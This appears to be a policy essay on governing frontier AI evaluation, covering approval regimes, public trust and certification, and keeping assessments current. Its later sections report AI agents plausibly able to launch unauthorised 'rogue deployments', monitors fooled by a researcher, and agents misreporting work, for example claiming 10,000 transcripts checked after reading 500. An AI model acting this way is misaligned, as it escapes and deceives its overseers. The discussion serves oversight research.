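The best argument for copying drug approval is that companies would produce much better evidence. Drug companies pay for large trials because they can't sell new drugs without them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is a lot for a research group but very little for a frontier developer. If approval depended on a trial like that, developers would probably pay for bigger ones.

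Approval would also take the final decision away from the company that profits from a release. The case for this is in one way stronger for AI than for drugs, because patients choose to take the risk, unlike the victims of an AI-assisted attack. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

The most serious argument against copying it is that AI has no equivalent of a clinical trial that regulators broadly trust. If an agency used the hypothetical test from the discussion of proof and blocked every flagged model, it would block 95 safe models and 40 dangerous ones, and approve ten dangerous ones. Officials could use their judgement instead, but the resulting licences might reassure people more than they should.

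Approval for specific uses is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but people use these models for almost anything, including things their developers never thought of. A ten-month review would take longer than many models stay at the frontier, and it would delay useful applications as well as harmful ones. The largest companies could most easily bear the cost.

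Approval at the point of sale would also have come too late to prevent the incidents of 2026, which happened while companies were testing models internally. Drug law requires clearance earlier, before a company exposes anyone to an experimental drug. The AI equivalent would be clearance before a company gives a new model powerful tools or lets it work unsupervised. That would address the danger better than a release licence, but it would involve officials in a company's daily research.

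The power to make binding decisions doesn't guarantee good ones, either. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its outside advisers had overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that it worked, and the manufacturer later stopped selling it. But the advisers' votes and the agency's reasoning were public, so people could see that the agency had gone against the advice and argue about why.

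*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a different model in July, a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It also reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test models before deployment. FINRA is a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for and the government supervises. A similar body for AI could hire experts faster than a government agency and change its tests more easily. But FINRA can discipline brokers because most of them can't legally do business with the public without joining. An AI body would lack that power if companies could leave after a bad result.

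Even without a full approval system, governments could require developers to respond in writing to any serious finding within a fixed period, let the evaluator retest, and give a regulator the power to restrict the model if the problem remains. This would work even with imperfect tests, because a company that disputed a finding could present its evidence. Mandatory approval makes most sense for narrower dangers that testers can measure fairly directly, such as a model's ability to break into well-protected networks, and will be harder to justify for pandemic risks until better trials exist.

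## Whether better evidence produces public trust

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both give public trust as a reason for outside testing. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is the wrong thing to aim for directly. The public decides whether to trust, and an audit helps only if it shows who is trustworthy. An audit that led people to trust a dishonest bank would be worse than no audit.

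People often trust too much or too little. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff while he ran an enormous fraud. Some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles, which is far more dangerous than the vaccine. A rise in trust is therefore good only if the institution deserves it.

### What an evaluation can show about a company

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They name three grounds for it:

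- **Ability** is skill in a particular area. A company may be excellent at training models and poor at keeping them secure.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

A perceived lack of any of the three can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, so two people with the same information about a company may reach different conclusions.

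Evaluations can be most informative about ability, as long as they test the relevant kind. The public needs to know whether a company can control its model, and a high score on a hacking benchmark shows only what the model can do. Tests of filters, monitors and security provide direct evidence about the company's control.

Evaluators can also gather evidence about integrity by comparing what a company did with what it said, as METR did with Anthropic's public risk report.

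Benevolence is the hardest part of trustworthiness to establish. A company that fixes a dangerous flaw may care about the public or may only fear a lawsuit, and the fix looks the same either way. The best evidence is probably what a company does when safety costs it money and nobody is forcing it to act. Evaluators who work inside a company could record such decisions.

### The argument that trust depends on evidence

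The case for treating evidence as a prerequisite for public trust goes roughly like this:

1. Members of the public can't check frontier AI for themselves.
2. They can therefore have good reason to trust it only if someone else gives them reliable evidence.
3. If institutions supply that evidence, people will trust them.

People can't check the safety of frontier AI for themselves. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot can find out whether it writes good recipes, but not whether it would help someone make a virus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that people depend on far more information than they could ever verify. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) reports that respondents to a US government consultation said even specialists often lack the access they need to evaluate frontier AI.

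Warranted trust needs evidence, but that evidence need not come from evaluations. Airline passengers have good reason to trust airliners without reading test reports, because they know that crashes are rare and that regulators can ground a plane. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so warranted trust in it has to rely more on evaluations.

The evidence also has to be usable. O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms, which are so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The doctors may be trustworthy, but the forms give patients no way to tell. A risk report hundreds of pages long has the same problem. Most readers can't judge a confidence interval around a time horizon, but they can use a plain statement of whether the company kept its promises, who checked, and what the company refused to show the checkers.

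Evidence that covers only one part of a company's work, such as its filters, isn't enough to warrant trust in the company as a whole, even if the evidence is good and usable.

Good evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to trust something. Madoff's clients trusted him without it, and some parents refused the MMR vaccine despite it. O'Neill observed that institutions had spent twenty or thirty years strengthening accountability to raise trust, while polls generally showed trust falling. This doesn't prove that accountability caused the fall, since there were real scandals in those years and trust might otherwise have fallen further. But it counts against the idea that supplying evidence will make people trust an institution.

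A simple calculation shows why evidence might not raise trust even if everyone interprets it perfectly. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies are trustworthy, and people know this but can't tell which ones. An honest evaluator passes 90% of the trustworthy companies and, by mistake, 20% of the others:

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Chance that a company with this result is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
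| Passes | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Fails | 6 | 32 | 16% |

Before the evaluation, people should have given every company a 60% chance of being trustworthy. Afterwards, they should give 62 companies 87% and 38 companies 16%, which still averages 60%. People now know much more about which companies to trust, but their overall trust hasn't risen. It would rise only if people had been too suspicious at the start, or if companies behaved better because someone was checking.

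### What people tell pollsters

Several polls of American adults asked about trust in AI companies, the government and independent experts:

- Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* reports on a survey of 3,007 people in May 2025. Asked how far they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, 31% said "a lot" or "some", up from 21% in 2023.
- Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025 on who should test AI systems for safety before release. Independent experts got 72%, the government 48% and each company 37%; people could choose more than one.
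- Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government.
- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine its development. International scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above AI companies.
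- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,690 people in June 2026, in which 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Asked about a case involving Anthropic, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 30% chose the government and 14% the company. The other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation.

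All of these polls show a preference for independent experts, but companies come out ahead of the government in Fathom's poll and well behind it in Verasight's. Fathom asked about governing AI in general, while Verasight asked people to pick a side in one case. Neither result reliably measures how much Americans trust AI companies.

Brundage and colleagues cite polling of this kind as a sign that audits could answer public suspicion of "safety-washing", in which companies exaggerate how careful they are. This inference goes beyond the answers, because respondents give up nothing by supporting independent review, and they were not asked whether a good report would make them trust a company more.

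Combined survey scores can also hide the reasons for distrust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked whether the creators of large language models "put safety over profits", which concerns benevolence, and whether an AI's creators "can control all current and future versions" of it, which concerns ability. The researchers averaged these answers with answers to a general question about trust in companies, so a person who thinks AI companies are skilled but greedy could get the same score as one who thinks they mean well but lack the necessary skill. A successful test of safeguards might reassure the second person but not the first.

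People also use AI without trusting it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that AI use had increased significantly in a year while trust remained low and largely unchanged. The share who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% to 68%. In the 2025 survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 46% of AI users trusted AI's ability to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults, but people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it.

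Some of the variation has little to do with AI companies. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI was associated with whether they had used a language model, but also with their general trust in science and their attitude to precaution, both of which evaluators can do little to change.

### Experiments with labels and certificates

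*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results, from three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. The largest sample was chosen to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read about an invented AI system that judged job applications or recommended music. Some learned that a foundation had awarded it a certificate for trustworthy AI after a panel of experts checked it, and the others learned that it had no certificate.

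On a seven-point scale, belief in the system's competence averaged 4.27 without the certificate and 5.06 with it, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Belief in its goodwill and integrity rose more, from 3.75 to 4.69, although a certificate is weaker evidence of those qualities. The effect was about the same for job applications as for music.

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each person rated their trust in two AI systems from 0 to 100, then rated it again after learning that both systems had received a label. Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses, such as route planning. No control group rated the systems twice without a label, so some of the increase could have come from people guessing what the researchers expected.

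A German experiment found no increase in trust from better evidence. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to invest some of it through a financial adviser. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. Another got one certified by TÜV, a German inspection body well known for checking cars, and a third got one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The rest got a certified human adviser.

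Trust in the AI advisers averaged 3.16 out of 5 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. These figures give a 95% confidence interval for the certificate's effect of about a 0.3-point fall to a 0.1-point rise, so the study was large enough to rule out an effect like the British one. People given the proof felt they understood the adviser better but didn't trust it more.

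The wording probably explains part of the disagreement. The British participants read that certified systems met "established criteria to be considered trustworthy", which nearly gives them the answer, and the comparison group learned that their system lacked a certificate. The German participants read that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, and the comparison group read nothing about certificates. A label may raise trust much less when it comes with an honest account of its limits.

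The issuer of a label also matters. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, but that trust increased among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. When Scharowski et al. asked who should award labels, 49% of answers named the government, 37% named nongovernmental organisations and only 5% named companies. Americans might answer differently, given how few people in Fathom's poll trusted the federal government on AI.

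The AI systems in the British, Swiss and German experiments were all hypothetical, so their certificates were not based on real evidence. A fraudulent certificate with the same wording would have raised trust just as much. The experiments show that a label can change what people believe about a product, but not that it helps them tell good products from bad ones. They also measured customers' trust in a single application, which may not reliably predict whether citizens would trust OpenAI or Anthropic after an audit.

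### Bad news and the loss of trust

In the German experiment, investment returns affected trust far more than any certificate did. Half the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations between the two groups, even though the researchers had told everyone that the market was partly responsible.

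The loss also seems to have had more effect than the gain. Working back from the published averages, trust fell by roughly 0.6 points after the loss and rose by roughly 0.4 after the gain. The psychologist Paul Slovic had described this asymmetry in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). He asked 103 students how various invented news stories would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power station, and bad news had much larger effects than good news. Slovic gave several reasons:

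- an accident is a definite event, while safe operation is mostly a matter of nothing happening;
- people give more weight to bad news;
- they find the sources of bad news more believable;
- once they distrust someone, they avoid or discount evidence that might change their minds.

Publishing bad findings will probably lower trust in the short term, and often it should. If a company's monitors miss half of the dangerous actions in a test, people ought to trust its monitoring less, and a report that left their trust unchanged would have misled them.

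The harm comes when people react too strongly or blame the wrong company. In the invented example, 6 of the 38 companies that failed were trustworthy. If people stopped trusting any of the 38, average trust would fall from 60% to 54%, and those six would lose trust because of the evaluator's mistake. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them may also appear more dangerous than a rival that doesn't look. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about voluntary disclosure, which reveals a company's weaknesses to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors while a rival that discloses less avoids that exposure. Common reporting rules for every developer would reduce this problem.

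When a company publishes a failure before anyone else discovers it, readers should think less of its ability but more of its integrity. It is uncertain whether they would, because the label experiments didn't test this.

Evaluators have to protect their reputations because an evaluator who passes a model that later causes serious harm could lose more trust than years of accurate reports had earned. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, found that users' trust was fragile when labels were wrong.

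### What happened with genetically modified food

Genetically modified food shows that public and expert opinion can stay far apart even after extensive testing. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said such food is generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. About two thirds of the adults also thought that scientists didn't clearly understand the food's health effects, so many people doubted the experts' knowledge and not only the companies' motives.

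Mandatory labels may have reduced opposition to genetically engineered food in Vermont, even though they offered no new evidence that the food was safe. The state began requiring them in 2016. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) found in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* that opposition then fell by 19% there compared with the rest of the United States. Vermont wasn't chosen at random, so something else could have contributed. But the result fits the idea that people object less to a risk when they can see it and choose to avoid it.

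Safety data may not answer the public's objections to AI, since objections in the case of food also concerned corporate power and who would benefit. But AI companies shouldn't conclude that the public is simply mistaken about AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That gap of four percentage points is much smaller than the 51-point gap between scientists and the public on food.

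The labelling that may have worked in Vermont is also less useful for the worst risks from AI, because people can't opt out of an engineered pandemic the way they can decline to buy a labelled product.

### The 2026 case for certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certificates that would make trustworthy AI products stand out. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose a carefully tested product is worth $100 to a buyer and a careless one $60, and half the products are of each kind. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay about $80. If the careful product costs $90 to make, its maker loses money and leaves the market. A reliable certificate would let that company charge what its product is worth.

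A comparison of ten existing standards, laws and labels found that none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects. Only one, the Digital Trust Label, which Scharowski et al. had tested in Switzerland, gave buyers a strong signal. The proposed certificates would have several tiers, with higher tiers requiring stronger evidence of good results in real use. Independent bodies would assess whole products, including how people use them, and keep assessing them after release.

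They respond to the objection that buyers may not care by proposing to build certificates into purchasing rules, insurance and investment decisions. This has a precedent in SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how companies protect customer data, which spread because large customers began to insist on it.

This is a good argument for products such as hiring software or medical assistants, where the buyer has a reason to want the safer version. It is weaker for the most serious risks from frontier models. If a company buys a coding agent that later helps criminals attack a hospital, the company may lose nothing. A buyer might even prefer a model with fewer safeguards because it refuses less often. Certificates can't correct this through the market alone, so regulators would have to require them or make developers pay for the damage.

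People can also read more into a certificate than its issuer checked. Tausch and colleagues cite earlier research in which a seal about an online shop's business and security practices led customers to expect better products. People could similarly take a certificate for data protection as a sign that a model can't help anyone make a weapon. And when certification is voluntary, people can infer little from a missing certificate, because the product may have failed or may never have been assessed. In the British experiment, people who had seen a certified system rated the competence of an uncertified one 0.3 points lower, so a small company waiting for its first assessment could lose customers unfairly.

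Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not directly test whether their certificates would raise trust. Connecticut may provide such a test. In June 2026, its governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet goals that the state sets. The state could survey users before and after, and check whether certified systems cause fewer problems.

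The programme will also need a credible response to failure. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences. Frontier evaluations currently meet neither condition well, because evaluators have conflicts of interest and many findings have no documented response.

### Whether participation matters as much as proof

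In Slovic's study, the only piece of good news about the nuclear power station that had a substantial effect on trust was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to close the plant if they thought it unsafe. This is modest evidence, because the students were predicting their own reactions to an invented story. But unlike a better safety report, the board would let people who lived with the risk act on what they learned.

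Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that their trust in senior managers rose after the company introduced an appraisal system they found more acceptable. The new system affected trust by changing employees' views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity. This suggests that how an organisation makes judgements can affect trust, although employees know their managers far better than the public knows an AI company.

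Participation can also improve the evidence. Scharowski et al. asked 12 people what the four criteria on the Swiss label meant to them. Eleven understood "security" as the label's designers did, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. The designers could have certified a product as fair while most of its users were worried about something else. Papakonstantinou and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can credibly certify that a system serves a community unless that community has helped define what counts as a benefit.

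Public participation can't replace technical work. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted users to certify AI "quite democratically", but labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular option. A citizens' panel can't discover whether a model helps novices grow a virus. A laboratory trial might, but it can't settle how much of that risk people should have to accept. A company that consults the public and then ignores the answers also gives people a good reason to trust it less.

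Better evidence and public trust would work best together if the public had some control over what evaluators investigate. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could set several of the questions for each major assessment, such as whether the company had broken any promises since the last assessment. The evaluators would answer in plain language, and the company would have to respond to the panel in public. Researchers could introduce the panel for some assessments and not others, then measure whether people became better at telling careful companies from careless ones and whether they trusted the companies more.

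## How assessments can keep up with faster models

METR published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on May 19, 2026, and summarised the findings in its *Progress Report* (2026). The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible "in the coming months". But it had studied the models no later than mid-March, so two of those months had passed before the report was published.

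An evaluation's findings can become outdated before anyone uses them. Suppose testers establish that a model behind a filter can't break into a business network. The company might then train the model further, give it new tools, loosen the filter because customers complain about refusals, or let the model run all weekend instead of checking it every hour. Even if the company changes nothing, attackers could find a new way past the filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks".

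### How much changes before anyone reads the result

If a measured ability doubles every d months, and assessment and publication take t months, then by publication day the best models' ability has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time for the length of task that models can finish at roughly 3.6 months. For a four-month assessment, the factor is

2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.16

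If an assessment is published four months after testing begins, and the best model at the start could finish 40-hour tasks, the best model on publication day could finish tasks of about 86 hours. A four-month gap is realistic, since METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered models as of July 15 and came out 113 days after that date.

The formula assumes steady growth at a known rate, but the rate has changed before. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year, as Cotra notes. Someone who relied on a six-month doubling time would have expected 59% growth in four months instead of 116%. The rate could also rise again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*,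 2026). If such AI halved the doubling time, the factor for a four-month assessment would be 4.7.

The ability that matters may also grow more slowly than the one METR measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The starting level cancels out of the formula, so that gap alone wouldn't affect it, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. If ability at messy work takes eight months to double, it grows by 41% in four months.

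Finally, a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Fithian showed that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. A small gain could also matter more than a doubling if it removes the last obstacle to an attack.

Even a rough figure can help a company set a safety margin. If it has to act before its models can finish 40-hour tasks, and an assessment takes four months, it should act when they can finish tasks of about 18.5 hours. That margin covers only the delay, so the company would need a larger one to allow for weak elicitation. To keep growth during the assessment below 20%, evaluators would have to test and publish within about four weeks.

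The factor depends only on the ratio of the time an assessment takes (t) to the time models take to improve (d). Halving t or doubling d would cut the factor from 2.16 to 1.47.

### Faster assessment

Brundage and colleagues suggest choosing each assessment method according to how quickly the thing being assessed changes. Auditors would periodically study a company's management and safety culture in depth, and review them again after a major release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor what changes daily, such as a model's answers through its public interface or the settings of the system around it.

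Continuous monitoring can miss anything its designers didn't think to look for, and a capable agent might interfere with it. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because they have to write out their reasoning to do difficult tasks. If the monitors had been reading the researcher's notes in the same way, they would have caught the attacks almost immediately.

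Reviews triggered by specified changes depend on a good list of triggers. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes legislation that Amodei proposed in November, which would require companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. But a company can make many small changes that each fall short of a trigger and together add up to a large change, so reviewers should compare each version with the last one they fully assessed.

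Evaluators can also write expiry conditions into their reports. METR's reassurance about monitors could carry a condition such as "valid while models must write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and no later than September 1" (the wording and date are invented). Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Often only the company will know when this happens, so it would need a duty to report it. The date is a backstop because anyone can check whether it has passed.

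AI systems could speed up most of the work of assessing models by writing test tasks, marking answers and reading transcripts. Running tests is already easy to automate, and METR has let others use Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale. Judgement is harder to automate. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

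Relying on AI to assess AI is risky because an assessment is itself a hard task whose result is difficult to check. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. An agent asked to search 10,000 transcripts for signs of sabotage might read 500 and report that all 10,000 were clean. An agent closely related to the model under test may also share its blind spots. Using another developer's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since developers train their models in similar ways.

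Evaluators can test an AI reviewer by hiding known faults in the transcripts. If the reviewer finds all of 60 planted faults, the rule of three suggests that it misses no more than about 5% of faults like those. Real sabotage may be harder to spot than anything the evaluators planted, so people still need to read a random sample of the transcripts.

More trained staff and funding would help with all of these methods. METR acknowledges that its limited capacity can delay its measurements of new models or make it skip some releases. Donors have supported its hiring, and its recruits include researchers from top PhD programmes. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, 11 jurisdictions now have an AI safety institute or a similar body, and these also need qualified examiners. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to help the field grow without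 lowering its standards.

But testers take time to train, and adding more shortens only part of an assessment. If testing takes two of the four months, and writing and company review take the other two, doubling the number of testers would save at most one month. Saving that month would lower the factor from 2.16 to 1.78.

### Waiting for the evidence

Developers could instead slow down to let evaluators catch up. Amodei proposes that a company with a significantly more capable new model wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Evaluators could test the model during the wait, but an assessment as slow as METR's 113-day review would finish too late.

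Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier". The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

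Several forecasters have estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a different measure, a 15% cap on the share of a company's computing used for research on new capabilities.

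| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
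| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the one for the training delay is slightly too low. The estimates for waiting periods come from the same group's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. A wait gains less than one might expect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Delaying a single training run gains even less because Anthropic's other research continues.

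In September, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Of the measures in the table, only the cap on computing would gain even a year. However, the estimate of two or three days covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and leaves out how well Anthropic will have protected the model by then. If six weeks of security work prevents a theft of the model's weights, that work will be worth far more than a few extra days.

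A fixed waiting period ends on schedule even if the evidence is still missing. A government could instead block a model until its developer shows that it is safe enough, and Amodei wants governments to have that power. Lifland supports this, but thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He and his colleagues prefer to limit computing power, which is easier to measure than safety.

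### Objections to slowing down

One objection is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does best by defecting. A company may want the whole industry to slow down and still be afraid to go first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China didn't slow down, the 3.5 to 5 months in the table would use up roughly 30% to 80% of a six-to-12-month lead.

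A law that applied to every American company would solve the dilemma within the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would probably slow Chinese companies too, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less capable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises much of Amodei's argument but agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. These replies are fairly convincing for a wait of a few months, but much weaker for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small. He accepts that such a long slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

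Enforcement is also difficult. An outsider can't easily see which model a company's researchers are using. A company could also release its improvements in small steps, none of them "significantly" better than the last. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing and that an independent auditor check the figures.

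Companies could also game the limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested, as Kaplan warned in Anthropic's reply. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would be harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

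The third objection is that people would lose benefits. Amodei started out as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and he opposes a halt partly because AI could speed up that work. A waiting period would sacrifice far less than a halt, since it restricts only one use of a new model and lets a company sell it to hospitals and laboratories in the meantime. The cap on computing might also help current users. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. But people who need what only a later model can do would have to wait longer. The argument for making them wait is that society also needs time to prepare, or as Altman put it, "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

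### Changing the method without moving the line

Evaluators have to revise their methods as models improve, and a revision can change a result even if the model stays the same. When METR adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. If a company had set a threshold of three hours, a 55% rise would have put a model over it by raising its estimate from two hours to 3.1 hours.

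METR called the new method version 1.1, kept a record of version 1.0, and published its code and data. It gave old and new estimates for the same models, and reported that its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 had fallen from 109 days to 89. It explained that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, so readers could see how much of the change came from the tasks.

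A company that revises its own threshold has more to gain from the outcome, so it should do more to show that it isn't changing the rules to suit itself. Besides applying the old and new versions to the same model, it could announce the revision before it knows how that model will score. It should also publish a reason that critics can check. A specific reason, such as "Our graders wrongly passed 12% of failed attempts" (an invented figure), is better than the general one Anthropic gave for revising its weapons threshold in May.

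Advance notice would also close the 30-day gap in the New York and Illinois laws, which let a company release a model under a new rule before publishing the rule. The notice should describe the kind of change but leave out the test questions, because developers could use them for training. A company should be able to tighten a rule immediately, since urgent precautions shouldn't have to wait, but loosen it only after giving notice. If a revision makes some models look safer and others more dangerous, as METR's could have done, the company can assess each model under both the old and new rules and act on the more worrying result until the notice period ends.
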